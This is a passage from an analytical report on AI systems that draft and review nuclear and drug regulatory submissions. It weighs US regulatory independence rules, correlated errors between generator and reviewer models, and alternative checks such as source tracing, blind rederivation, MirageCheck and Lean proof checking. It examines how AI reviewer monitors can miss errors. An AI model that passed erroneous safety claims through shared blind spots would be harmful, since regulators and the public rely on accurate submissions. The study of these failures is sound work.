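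The argument for having the regulator review with AI rests on an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications, which found that 95% of interactions had no "blocking" issue. If that is right, applicants and regulators spend months exchanging letters about issues that would not have stopped the project.

But a question can be non-blocking and still important for safety. If an NRC engineer asked about the leak limit of 10,500 cc/s in the Idaho draft, the applicant could correct it to 5,500 in an afternoon and the review would continue. An agent might handle that exchange well, since the right number is in the design document. The mistaken fuel temperature is a harder case. The NRC's agent could request the basis for the number, and the applicant's agent could send the paragraph the generator misread. If the NRC's agent misread it too, the question would close without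 an engineer on either side having seen it.

The agents would also have to recognize the other 5% in advance, whereas the analysis could classify interactions after they happened. In a set of 1,200 interactions, 5% is about 60, and missing even a few could be serious.

Dave projects that a review would cost $28 million and take 15 months, compared with $500 million and seven years for NuScale's first design. No applicant appears to have used the process, so these figures are projections, although the slides label them a "current result". The projected time would meet the executive order's 18-month deadline, but the cost would exceed Dave's $10 million target.

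The projections are also hard to reconcile. Going from seven years to 15 months is an 82% cut, but Dave's conclusions give savings of 65% in time and up to 77% in labour. A 65% cut to 15 months would have to start from about 43 months, so the figures must use different baselines.

The comparison with NuScale overstates the possible time saving, because faster messages would not have spared NuScale's engineers the rework that followed its design changes. The NRC has since completed the safety review of NuScale's US460 design in 22 months. The second review was presumably easier, but its length suggests that the saving over current practice would be months rather than years.

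### The case for AI at the regulator

The agencies have good reasons to use these tools despite the risk of shared errors. A power uprate reviewer may need to know how the NRC treated the same question at another plant ten years ago, and search software can find that much faster than a person can. Athni gives the example of an FDA reviewer assessing a new surgical implant who needs earlier submissions, trial results and safety reports that were once stored in separate systems. Wagner adds that AI can apply the same standards to thousands of submissions, which would reduce differences between reviewers. However, an AI that reviews every submission the same way will also repeat its mistakes across them.

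Staff shortages are probably the most pressing reason for regulators to review with AI. The FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in 2025, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that it was still short of staff. In May, FedScoop described high attrition and growing workloads at the NRC, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power* notes that the NRC expects a big increase in applications. But as Athni points out, an agency that is short of reviewers is also short of people to verify what the AI produces. Staff who rely on summaries may gradually lose the skill to judge the original evidence. And once one tool searches all of an agency's data, a single retrieval error can affect a whole review.

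An AI check with correlated errors can still be useful. In the example above, the regulator's AI reviewer caught about half of the errors that reached it, which is a gain unless NRC staff read much less closely as a result.

Both agencies promise that people will stay in charge. The NRC does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement, and Nakanishi insists in the slides on a human in the loop and carefully selected documents. The FDA promises in its announcement that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Such checking is hard to reconcile with very large time savings, because properly verifying a summary of a study means reading the study. According to Hogan Lovells, FDA officials said in May that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they would not rule that out in future.

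These safeguards concern who makes the decision, but they don't address errors shared by the applicant's AI and the regulator's, which a human reviewer may accept along with the summary. Chew and Yang suggest that drug companies ask the FDA which model it is using on their submissions. Disclosure by applicants would be more useful for catching errors. If they named the models used to draft and review a submission before filing it, NRC staff with access to several models through USAi could at least choose a different one, although models from rival developers often make the same mistakes.

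## What existing rules mean by independent verification

US regulations have required independent checks of nuclear design work since the 1970s. They define independence mainly by who does the checking. That definition works less well when the designer and the checker use the same AI model, because both can pass on its mistakes.

Regulations bind every applicant they cover, and an industry standard binds a company that has committed to follow it. Draft guidance is not binding. None of the main regulations and standards mentions reviewer agents, so applying these rules to a reviewer agent takes some interpretation.

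### The design-checking rule for nuclear plants

Criterion III of the NRC's quality assurance rules (Appendix B to Part 50, current eCFR text) requires applicants to verify that a design is adequate. The checkers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", but they may work for the same organization.

The criterion gives design reviews, alternate or simplified calculations, and test programmes as examples of how to check. Both a calculation by a different method and a review by a colleague who reads the same documents in the same way can satisfy the criterion, but the review is more likely to repeat the original error.

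Criterion III covers design, but it is unclear how far it extends to writing about a design. It explicitly applies to accident analyses, so if an AI calculated how much a containment building would leak in an accident, someone else would have to check the work. An AI that only turned a finished analysis into licensing text, as Gordian did, might fall outside the rule. The appendix's list of covered activities includes designing, purchasing, repairing and refuelling but not drafting an application, although the list is not exhaustive.

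The distinction does not always hold in practice. Criterion III also requires applicants to make sure that the plant's specifications, drawings and procedures correctly reflect the design bases in the licence application. If an application gave the containment leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of 5,500, staff who followed it could write the wrong limit into the test procedure.

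### Can an AI be the "other" individual or group?

Appendix B does not define "individuals or groups", and the NRC does not appear to have ruled on whether the phrase could include software. The rest of the appendix makes it hard to read the phrase that way. Under Criterion I, the people and organizations responsible for quality assurance need enough authority to identify problems and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule", and whoever is in charge must have direct access to management. Criterion II requires personnel to be trained. These provisions make sense for people, so the natural reading is that a person or team does the checking and a reviewer agent is one of their tools.

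Criterion I lets an applicant delegate quality assurance work to "contractors, agents, or consultants". "Agents" has its ordinary legal meaning here of people or companies that act on someone else's behalf, so it does not refer to AI agents. The applicant keeps responsibility for the programme whoever does the work.

If this reading is right, compliance depends on who checks the work and hardly at all on which models they use. Suppose one engineer uses a model to prepare an accident analysis, and a second engineer checks it with a reviewer agent that runs on the same model. This probably complies if the second engineer takes responsibility for the check, even if the agent misses most of the errors in the analysis. If the first engineer instead uses a reviewer agent that runs on another developer's model, and nobody else looks at the work, this probably does not comply, although that agent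 might catch more errors.

AI also makes it less clear who "performed" a design. The first engineer could claim that the model performed it, and so be free to check it. The parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, reproduced by FindLaw, prevents this by excluding people who "were responsible for the original design", since the engineer was responsible whatever software produced the design. The argument looks weak under Appendix B too, but it is easier to make there because the rule uses the word "performed".

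### The NQA-1 standard

Applicants commonly meet Appendix B by following NQA-1, a quality assurance standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that the NRC has endorsed. NQA-1 also requires a person or group other than the designer to verify a design, and adds that the verifier must be competent. A cursory review by the designer's supervisor does not count as verification. The supervisor may verify the design only in limited circumstances, for example if the supervisor did not dictate the design approach or choose the design inputs.

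The restriction on supervisors exists because people are poor at spotting errors they helped to cause. A supervisor who chose the wrong pressure for a calculation would probably accept it again when checking the result. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer agent that gets its documents and instructions from the generator's team, though NQA-1's restriction covers only people. The ban on cursory reviews is also relevant to DOE's plan, since an expert who skims 208 pages and signs because an agent marked them "ready" has done little more than a cursory review.

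NQA-1 has a separate rule for computer programs used in design analysis. A company can verify a program in advance by showing that it gives correct solutions within defined limits. Otherwise, the company has to verify the results each time it uses the program.

Engineers can verify a conventional leak-rate program in advance by comparing its answers with known solutions across a range of pressures and temperatures. They probably could not do the same for a language model that reads free text, because nobody can define the range of passages it might misread. If an AI contributed to a design analysis, the company would therefore probably have to verify the AI's results each time.

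### Who answers for a false statement

Section 50.9, reproduced in NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires the information an applicant provides to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule applies however the applicant produced the information, and its text makes no exception for mistakes by contractors or software. An applicant can breach it even if nobody knew the statement was false.

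The same duty applies under the NRC's other licensing routes. The eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* sets it out for Part 52, which covers combined and manufacturing licences, among others. The eCFR's version for Part 53, the newer framework for reactors of any technology, extends to companies that seek approval of a design without applying to build a plant.

A wrong page number would rarely be material, but misstating the fuel's safety limit as the top of its normal operating range probably would be, because NRC staff could rely on that misstatement when they judged the margin for faults.

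The company's representative must also sign the application under oath or affirmation. A separate rule on deliberate misconduct covers individuals, including contractors, who submit information they know to be inaccurate or incomplete. If the generator, the reviewer agent and the expert all honestly missed a material error, the company would still have breached section 50.9, but the individuals would probably not have committed deliberate misconduct. The company might recover some of its costs from the AI vendor, depending on their contract, but it could not transfer to the vendor the duty it owes the NRC.

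The second half of section 50.9 is harder to apply to AI. An applicant has two working days to notify the NRC of information that it "has identified" as having significant implications for public safety. Suppose a reviewer agent warns that a building's measured leak rate is above the safety limit, but the warning sits unread among 300 others. The applicant could argue that it had identified nothing, because no person had recognized the problem. The NRC could reply that the applicant had chosen the agent to identify problems on its behalf. An applicant that keeps the agent's warnings therefore needs someone to read them.

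### A proposed alternative to Appendix B

The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let some applicants use a different quality assurance standard under a voluntary Appendix T. The comment period closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). As of 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final rule for 26 February 2027. That date could change, since the NRC announced its rule on DOE-authorized designs about two weeks before the date listed on the same timeline.

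Appendix T keeps nearly the same test of independence. Applicants would need to have designs verified by "individuals or groups other than those who performed the work". They would also need to arrange independent assessments by technically qualified people with enough authority and freedom from line management.

Its treatment of software matters more for AI. Applicants would have to apply software quality assurance to programs used for design analysis or design verification. They would have to follow a recognized software engineering standard and document, manage and control each program throughout its life.

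The software rule would probably cover a reviewer agent that helped verify a design. The company would then need records of the model's version and configuration, the subjects of the Fission Stack essay's first two questions. The rule might not cover an agent that only compared a chapter with NRC guidance, because that agent would not be verifying the design. It might therefore exclude the kind of reviewer DOE has described.

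Appendix T would also be available only for repeat plants. An applicant would have to identify an earlier plant that had been designed, built and operated, and show that any changes from it were limited. The proposal treats a design as first-of-a-kind until someone has built and run it at commercial scale. A developer moving from a small DOE demonstration to its first commercial reactor would presumably still have to use Appendix B.

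In some cases, the proposal would end the NRC's direct oversight of suppliers, but applicants would still have to assess and audit them. If a vendor sold AI review as part of design verification, the quality of the applicant's audit could matter a great deal, because the NRC might never inspect the vendor.

### What the NRC has told applicants

NRC officials have discussed AI in general terms. In February 2025, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, described federal regulations as fairly flexible but said the question became "a little more nuanced" when verifying that an AI system was explainable. The agency was considering a single guide for both its staff and applicants.

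The NRC found its framework generally sufficient in an assessment published in October 2024. The assessment covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the NRC's page about preparing for AI. However, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that 71 of the guides had potential gaps. The gap categories include special computations and software for critical applications, but none specifically covers AI that writes or reviews an application.

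The working group preferred new guidance to either a new regulation or no change. It considered relying on professional societies' existing AI standards one of the less desirable options because it found that they did not readily fill the gaps. Dennis warned that without guidance, applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether an application is complete, and recommended early meetings with NRC staff.

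The NRC knows that the industry is building these tools. The agendas in its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* show that its March 2026 symposium included talks by Everstar, by Idaho National Laboratory on writing and reviewing DOE safety analyses with AI, and by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, on a pilot called RegCheckr. A talk at an NRC event does not mean the agency has approved the tool. As of early December 2026, the NRC does not appear to have said publicly whether an AI review can count as verification under Appendix B. An applicant that wants to rely on an AI review should ask the NRC before applying.

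### Three kinds of independence for software

Software engineers define independence more fully. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. The NRC has endorsed a version of the standard for software in reactor safety systems. The standard does not apply to submissions, but its three categories are a useful test of whether a review is independent.

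Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own analysis tools where possible. The standard permits some shared tools, such as a simulation that would cost too much to build twice, but the checkers must test these for faults that could hide errors in the work they are checking.

A language model that acts as both generator and reviewer is a shared tool, and the small models in VeriMap would clearly fail a test of independence. Using a different model for review would help but might not be enough. If the reviewer searched the generator's document index and followed instructions from the generator's team, it could hardly have formed its own understanding of the plant.

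Managerial independence requires a separate organization to decide what to check and how. That organization must also be free to report its findings without the developers' approval. A vendor could run its reviewer agent on a rival's model and still not meet these requirements if the drafting team decided which warnings reached the expert.

Financial independence means that a separate organization controls the budget for checking, so the developers cannot cut it when money or time runs short. For AI agents, the budget includes how long a model may work. If the drafting team sets a turn limit like the Idaho tool's, it also controls how thorough the review can be.

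IEEE 1012 recognizes both full independence and weaker arrangements, and projects can choose among them according to the consequences of failure. Technical, managerial and financial independence all matter for AI review, because a separate company with its own budget could still use the same model that wrote the draft. Managerial and financial independence would protect the company's warnings from interference but would not make the model better at detecting its own errors.

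### The aviation rule on tools

DO-178C, the standard that developers of aircraft software usually follow to gain approval, is more direct about whether software can replace a human checker. It defines independent verification as verification by someone other than the developer, but allows a tool to do the equivalent of a person's work.

The developer may have to qualify the tool first, which means producing evidence that it does its job reliably. Qualification is necessary when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, explains what evidence to collect.

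The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be. Level 1 is the strictest. The table applies the levels for the most critical software to the tools used for submissions.

| How a company uses the AI | What could go wrong | Level by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, with no verification of the draft | It inserts an error | TQL-1 |
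| Reviewer agent whose pass also justifies dropping other checks | It misses an error that another check might have caught | TQL-4 |
| Reviewer agent that replaces only the check it performs | It misses an error | TQL-5 |
| Either system, with full verification of its output | The verification should catch the error | None |

The qualification level for a reviewer agent would therefore depend on how human experts used its verdict. If they verified the whole draft as they would without the agent, it would need no qualification but would save them no time. If they stopped checking references because the agent had checked them, it would need TQL-5. If they also skipped recalculating values or comparing the draft with the design documents because the agent had passed the draft, it would need TQL-4.

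Reviewers get lower levels on the assumption that a checking tool can miss errors but not introduce them. A reviewer agent that rewrites the draft or tells the generator what to write can do both, so by analogy it would belong in the first row of the table unless someone verified its changes.

To qualify a tool, the developer specifies what it must do and under what conditions, then tests it against those requirements. The developer also has to control the tool's version and configuration and reassess it after a change. A program that compares every number in a draft with a list of approved values might qualify without much difficulty. A language model that accepts 5% of wrong statements could not meet a requirement to flag all of them. The developer could lower the requirement to, say, 95%, but would then have to show how somebody would catch the other 5%.

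DO-330's supporting material also discusses using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, much as a reviewer agent would check a generator's output. The checking tool has to cover everything the omitted verification would have covered, and developers have to avoid common causes of error in the two tools. Using one language model for both roles would almost certainly not meet the second requirement. Two models from different developers would be more likely to meet it, but the company would need evidence that their errors differ.

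### Drug submissions and manufacturing

The FDA's main document on AI in drug applications mostly does not cover drafting tools. This draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), sets out seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. They include assessing how much a decision depends on the model and the consequences of a wrong decision.

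The draft excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as writing a submission, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It is unclear how far this exclusion covers a drafting tool that makes substantive errors. A company could argue that the tool changes only the description of a study's results. But if the company filed a summary that reversed a trend, as one by AutoIND did in its test, the FDA could misjudge a drug's risks. Whether or not the exclusion applies, the draft sets no test for a reviewer agent's independence.

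The rules on responsibility are clearer. The person who signs the FDA's standard application form certifies that the data and information "have been reviewed" and are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The form does not specify who must do the review, or whether software could. A wilfully false statement is a crime, but honestly missing an error that two AI systems had also missed would not normally be, though the FDA could still reject the application.

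In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. These include matching the level of checking to the risk and assessing the complete system, along with how people interact with the AI. Assessing the complete system is sensible advice for AI review, since scoring the writing AI and the reviewing AI separately would not reveal errors they share. But the principles are voluntary and do not define an independent reviewer.

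The rules are stricter for documents used to manufacture drugs. US regulations make a company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a Michigan drug manufacturer (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The agency told the firm that it "must review the AI generated documents to ensure they were accurate", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*.

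DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reads the FDA's letter as requiring approval by an authorized representative of the quality unit. If so, a second AI could assist that person but not replace them. Morgan Lewis's *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) concludes more broadly that companies remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including omissions. That fits the existing rules, but the letter concerns manufacturing records and does not settle how a company must check a clinical study report.

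The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published for consultation in July 2025, would go further for manufacturing. Critical applications could use only AI models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft specifically excludes large language models from these applications. Companies could use them for less critical work, with qualified staff responsible for making sure the output was suitable.

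Annex 22 also contains an independence rule for AI testing. People who have had access to a model's test data should not help train it. If a company is too small to keep the roles apart, someone who has seen the data may help train the model only alongside a colleague who has not. This rule protects the test from bias, but it does not require a reviewer model to differ from the generator. The annex would not apply to a reviewer agent used only to check a company's drug submissions.

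### Which reviewers would meet each rule

The first two columns of the table describe the rules and their status. The last two are interpretation, because no regulator appears to have decided these questions for a reviewer agent. They cover the case where no person repeats the agent's checks.

| Rule and status | Independence required | Same model as generator | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
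| Appendix B, Criterion III (binding for design work) | People other than the original designers | No, unless a second person takes responsibility for the check | Same answer |
| NQA-1 (binding on companies that commit to it) | Other competent people; verified programs or verified results | No | No |
| 10 CFR 50.9 (binding) | None, but material information must be complete and accurate | No defence if a material error remains | No defence if a material error remains |
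| Appendix T (proposed, for repeat plants) | Other people, and quality assurance for verification software | No | No |
| IEEE 1012 (software standard, by analogy) | Technical, managerial and financial, for full independence | No | Possibly, with separate sources, tools, management and budget |
| DO-178C and DO-330 (aviation, by analogy) | Another person or an equivalent tool, qualified if nobody verifies its output | Very unlikely | Possibly, if qualified and free of common causes |
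| FDA credibility guidance (January 2025 draft) | None specified for drafting or reviewing submissions | No test to meet | No test to meet |
| FDA and European joint principles (voluntary) | None specified | No test to meet | No test to meet |
| US drug manufacturing rules (binding) | Approval by the company's quality unit | No | No |
| EU Annex 22 (July 2025 draft, manufacturing only) | Separation of test data from training; qualified staff responsible for language-model output | No | No |

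## Checks that rest on separate evidence

A reviewer agent judges whether a draft looks right. Other checks compare the draft with something outside it, such as a design record, a fresh calculation or a second reading of the sources, so persuasive wording influences them less. Each misses some errors that another would find.

### Tracing a statement to its source

Mandelli and colleagues built a drafting tool for the AGN-201M, Idaho State University's small research reactor. The tool attaches an "evidence contract" to every passage it extracts. This record contains the document's name and location, the page, the section title, the time the software read the document, and a content hash. The hash is a fingerprint calculated from the text, so changing a single digit in the passage changes the hash. The record stays with the passage through retrieval and drafting, so a reader who doubts a sentence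 can open the cited page and confirm that the passage hasn't changed since the model used it.

The tool instructs the model to cite a passage for every factual claim. It keeps a version with the citations for auditors and one without them for other readers. Where the passages do not cover a required topic, the model must insert a marker that the information is unavailable. The first full draft contained 201 of these markers, in 28 of the 47 sections that the model wrote. An engineer can turn each marker into a request for a missing document, but might not notice a gap that the model had covered with fluent prose.

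The evidence contract proves where a passage came from, but not that the passage supports the sentence, is correct, or concerns the right plant. The passage may not support the sentence because the model chooses which passage to cite and can choose badly. The tool's first draft described the AGN-201M reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, when it is low-enriched. Retrieval had returned general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor, so a citation could have pointed to a genuine page about the wrong fuel.

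Another section left out the fuel's most distinctive feature, which is that it is made of uranium dioxide in polyethylene. Tracing sentences to their sources cannot reveal an omission, because there is no sentence to trace. The developers corrected both errors by directing the search to the reactor's own fuel specifications. They report that no unsupported claims remained after they redrafted nine sections, but they do not say who checked.

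The tool also records each document's amendment number and effective date. It searches current versions first and uses superseded ones only when the current ones lack enough evidence. This fallback can bring an old value into the draft with a valid citation. Printing the document's status beside each citation would warn the reader.

A reviewer still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. If the reviewer is a language model, the check again depends on a model's judgment, though on a much narrower question than whether a chapter is ready to submit.

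### Comparing numbers with a controlled database

A company can keep its important values in a controlled database, where only authorized engineers can change an entry and every change leaves a record. Software then extracts each number from the draft, finds the matching entry, converts the units and lists any differences. Once the software has found the right entry, its comparison gives the same result every time.

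Idaho has part of such a system. Sinha Roy and colleagues connected the Microsoft drafting tool to a central data hub containing design requirements for the test facility and the reactor. The hub is meant to be a "single source of truth", though people still maintain the links between its records by hand. The study used the hub to supply material for drafting, but a checker could query the same records. Some values, such as the shutdown margin (how securely the reactor stays off after a shutdown), would have been missing because engineers had not finalized them. A checker should report such values as unverified instead of passing them. If the generator takes its numbers from the same database, a match shows only that the generator copied them correctly.

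Software can also compare a draft's sections with one another, which needs no database. The scanner in the AGN-201M tool found three conflicts this way. The reactor's rated power differed between two chapters because one source gave a design limit from before an amendment. Two sections gave coolant flow rates measured under different conditions. Two chapters also differed on excess reactivity, a measure of how far the core could exceed a steady chain reaction. The team resolved all three conflicts within a working day.

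The scanner compares numbers as text, so it would flag 500 psi and 3.45 megapascals as a conflict even though they are the same pressure. Unit conversion is easy to add, but measurement conditions are harder to handle. Air leaking from a building at 10 psig expands as it escapes, so a leak of 5,500 cc/s measured at the pressure inside is about 9,200 cc/s at normal sea-level pressure and the same temperature. A database entry therefore needs to state the measurement conditions as well as the unit.

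Each entry should also say what kind of value it is, such as "operating range" or "safety limit". These labels could expose a wrong fuel temperature in a draft if the software matches the sentence to the right entry. A language model doing the matching might choose the safety limit because its number is the same as the one in the draft, and report that the draft is correct.

### Repeating the calculation

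Many numbers in a safety report, such as the highest fuel temperature in an accident or the radiation dose at the site boundary, are calculated. Tracing such a number to a calculation report shows only that it was copied correctly. A second engineer has to repeat the calculation to find out whether the result is right.

The engineer starts from approved inputs and runs a qualified engineering code, a program whose answers the company has tested against known solutions or experiments. The engineer then compares the result with the number in the draft, ideally using a tolerance the company set beforehand. Using a different program or a simplified hand calculation reduces the risk of repeating a fault in the first program. A hand calculation may be too rough to confirm the second decimal place, but it can quickly reveal a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

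If both engineers use the same wrong input, repeating the calculation will not expose the error. Repetition also provides little information about accidents that nobody thought to model. A qualified code may give poor answers outside the conditions the company tested it under, and an unusual reactor is more likely to fall outside them.

### Deriving the answer again without the draft

In a blind second derivation, a person or system receives the question, the definitions and the source documents, but not the draft. They record their own answer and the page that supports it, and somebody then compares the two. A wrong statement passes only if the second derivation reaches the same wrong answer:

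P(pass if the draft is wrong) = P(second answer is wrong, given that the draft is wrong) × P(the two wrong answers match)

Suppose the second answer is wrong on 20% of the items that the draft got wrong. If the two wrong answers match 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found for language models on multiple-choice questions, the check passes 20% × 60% = 12% of the wrong statements. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match and the check passes the full 20%. "What is the leak limit?" is therefore a better question than "Is the leak limit below 10,500?"

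Hiding the draft keeps it from influencing the second derivation, but any weakness the two derivations share remains. The small models that Jin and colleagues tested mostly repeated their errors when they answered again without seeing their first answers, and only 8.3% of 1,503 wrong answers became right. Another copy of the generator is therefore a poor choice for the second derivation, at least on tasks that are hard for the model. A person who knows the plant, or a program that reads the value directly from engineering records, would be better.

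This method can also find omissions, which the other checks mostly miss because they start from what the draft contains. A second team could list the plant's hazards from the design and site documents, then compare its list with the draft's. The method is too expensive to use for every statement, so a company would have to limit it to the values and hazards that matter most.

### Turning the review into a narrow test

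MirageCheck is Jin and colleagues' fix for the failures they found in VeriMap. It checks a narrower question about the evidence rather than whether the answer is right. It examines only answers that an ordinary review has accepted, so it can withdraw an approval but never grant one.

Its three steps are Contrast, Measure and Bind. Contrast turns the disagreement between the original answer and a rival into a neutral question. Measure has a fresh copy of the model answer that question from the image without seeing either answer. Bind tests which of the two answers, presented in random order, the recorded observation supports. The approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

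For the fuel temperature, the neutral question could be "What must operators do when the fuel reaches the higher value?" If the source paragraph requires a shutdown, that supports reading the higher value as a safety limit.

MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, against 72.9% for the ordinary check, but the published averages imply that it also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% against 84%. A pass from MirageCheck therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 62/39.5, or about 1.6, compared with 1.15 for the ordinary check. An answer with an even chance of being right would have about a 61% chance after passing MirageCheck, so a pass is still weak evidence. On the dataset of expert-level questions, MirageCheck's average success on right and wrong answers was 51.8%, hardly better than guessing.

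On a sample from one dataset, each step reduced the share of wrong answers that the method accepted. The full method accepted 53.0% of them. Leaving out Contrast raised this to 72.4%, and leaving out either of the other two steps raised it to 68.8%.

A separate experiment suggests why a narrow question helps. Five models judged whether a proposed location in an image was correct, for example whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre. They gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no extra information, and in 57.3% when given the coordinate that settled the question. A true coordinate for the other direction did not help, with 44.3% correct. Similarly, a reviewer agent may gain little from a large library of accurate documents unless it receives the passage that answers the question.

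The models often failed even when they had the deciding coordinate, although one line of code could have made the comparison. MirageCheck also uses the same model at every step, so the model can repeat an earlier misreading in the Measure step. For a safety report, a database lookup or a person could take over that step whenever the question has a definite answer.

### What a proof checker does differently

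Mathematics now has a clear example of a machine check that people can trust on AI-written work. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, though nobody could have read the whole proof in that time.

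A small program called the kernel checks the proof by applying a fixed set of logical rules to each step, and it rejects the proof if any step breaks them. How the author found the proof doesn't affect the result. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". A second language model instead estimates whether an argument holds up, using patterns learned from text similar to the generator's training data. It may accept a gap because the surrounding argument reads well, and it may give a different verdict when run again on the same argument.

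*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI work with malicious code that might try to deceive the user or exploit a bug. For such cases it recommends the tool comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks an exported copy outside it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the stated theorem, uses only permitted assumptions and passes the kernel's checks. This guarantee holds only if the kernel and the isolation work.

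The kernel can contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a 2026 spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. The traditional defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, although Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

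Even a perfect kernel can confirm only the theorem it is given. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that a valid check can certify the wrong theorem if ordinary mathematics is mistranslated into formal language. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

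Other AI-written proofs have a wider gap between the claim and the check. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper had been checked in Lean could easily be misled. A reviewer agent's "ready" can mislead in the same way if the reader does not know which statements the agent checked and against what.

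### Why most safety claims cannot take this form

A proof derives conclusions from definitions and assumptions. "The containment building leaks less than 5,500 cc/s at 10 psig" is a claim about welds and seals, and somebody has to pressurize the building to check it. A proof could establish that if the leak rate stays below the limit, and if the accident releases no more than a stated amount of radioactive material, the dose stays within the legal maximum. Both assumptions would still need other checks.

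Before engineers can write a term such as "adequate margin" as a formula, they have to decide how much margin is adequate, and that decision is much of what the regulator needs to judge. A formal model also covers only the hazards engineers put into it, so a proof of safety in every listed accident does not show safety in one they left out.

Regulators also need to understand the argument. The Riemann proof shows that a result can be certified before people understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide to the proof, and it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Mathematicians can accept a result and work out its explanation afterwards, but NRC staff would find it hard to do the same when deciding whether a reactor is safe.

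Software used in safety analysis is a better candidate. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a system that translates working cryptographic code into Lean. AI tools then write proofs that the code meets its specification, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. A similar method might one day confirm that a program converts units or calculates a leak rate correctly, though the engineer would still have to give the program the right input.

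### The leak rate under each check

In the Idaho case, the draft gave a leak limit of 10,500 cc/s instead of 5,500, and no source document supported the higher figure. The table shows how each check would probably handle this error.

| Check | What it compares | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracing | The sentence and the cited passage | Yes, if someone reads the passage |
| Controlled database | The drafted limit and the approved entry | Yes, if the entry exists and the software finds it |
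| Comparison of sections | The limit in different chapters | Only if another chapter gives 5,500 |
| Recalculation | The reported dose and a new result | Only if the new calculation uses the drafted limit |
| Blind second derivation | The drafted limit and a fresh reading of the design document | Yes, unless the second reader makes the same mistake |
| Contrast, Measure and Bind | The drafted limit, a rival and a fresh observation | Probably, if the rival is 5,500 |
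| Proof checker | A formal conclusion and its assumptions | No, if 10,500 is one of the assumptions |

The errors that a recalculation can catch depend on where the engineer gets the leakage limit. Suppose the accident chapter reports a dose of 1 millisievert, calculated with the correct limit, and the dose is proportional to the leakage. An engineer who repeats the calculation with the drafted limit gets about 1.9 millisieverts, which shows that the submission is inconsistent. An engineer who uses the approved limit of 5,500 from the design document gets 1 millisievert, which confirms the analysis but doesn't reveal that the submission states the wrong limit elsewhere.

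The easiest check would have been a plain text search for "10,500" in the source documents. This search would not catch an error like Gordian's, where the safety limit and the operating range both appear in the sources. Catching that error requires a labelled database entry or a fresh reading by someone who knows the difference between the two.

If the design document itself contained the wrong limit, only a check against the calculation or requirement behind that limit would have a good chance of finding the error. A leak test would not show which limit was right, because a building that leaks 4,000 cc/s meets both.

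### Records needed to repeat a review

The checks on the Riemann proof also set a good standard for record-keeping. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the software versions, the permitted assumptions, file hashes, and the result of each check, with finishing times and logs for many of them. It also states which checks had not yet finished. An AI agent, Claude Code, ran the tools, but the proof checkers determined the results. Rubinstein published the scripts for a separate check and a dated log that includes the problems encountered, so that anyone can repeat the check.

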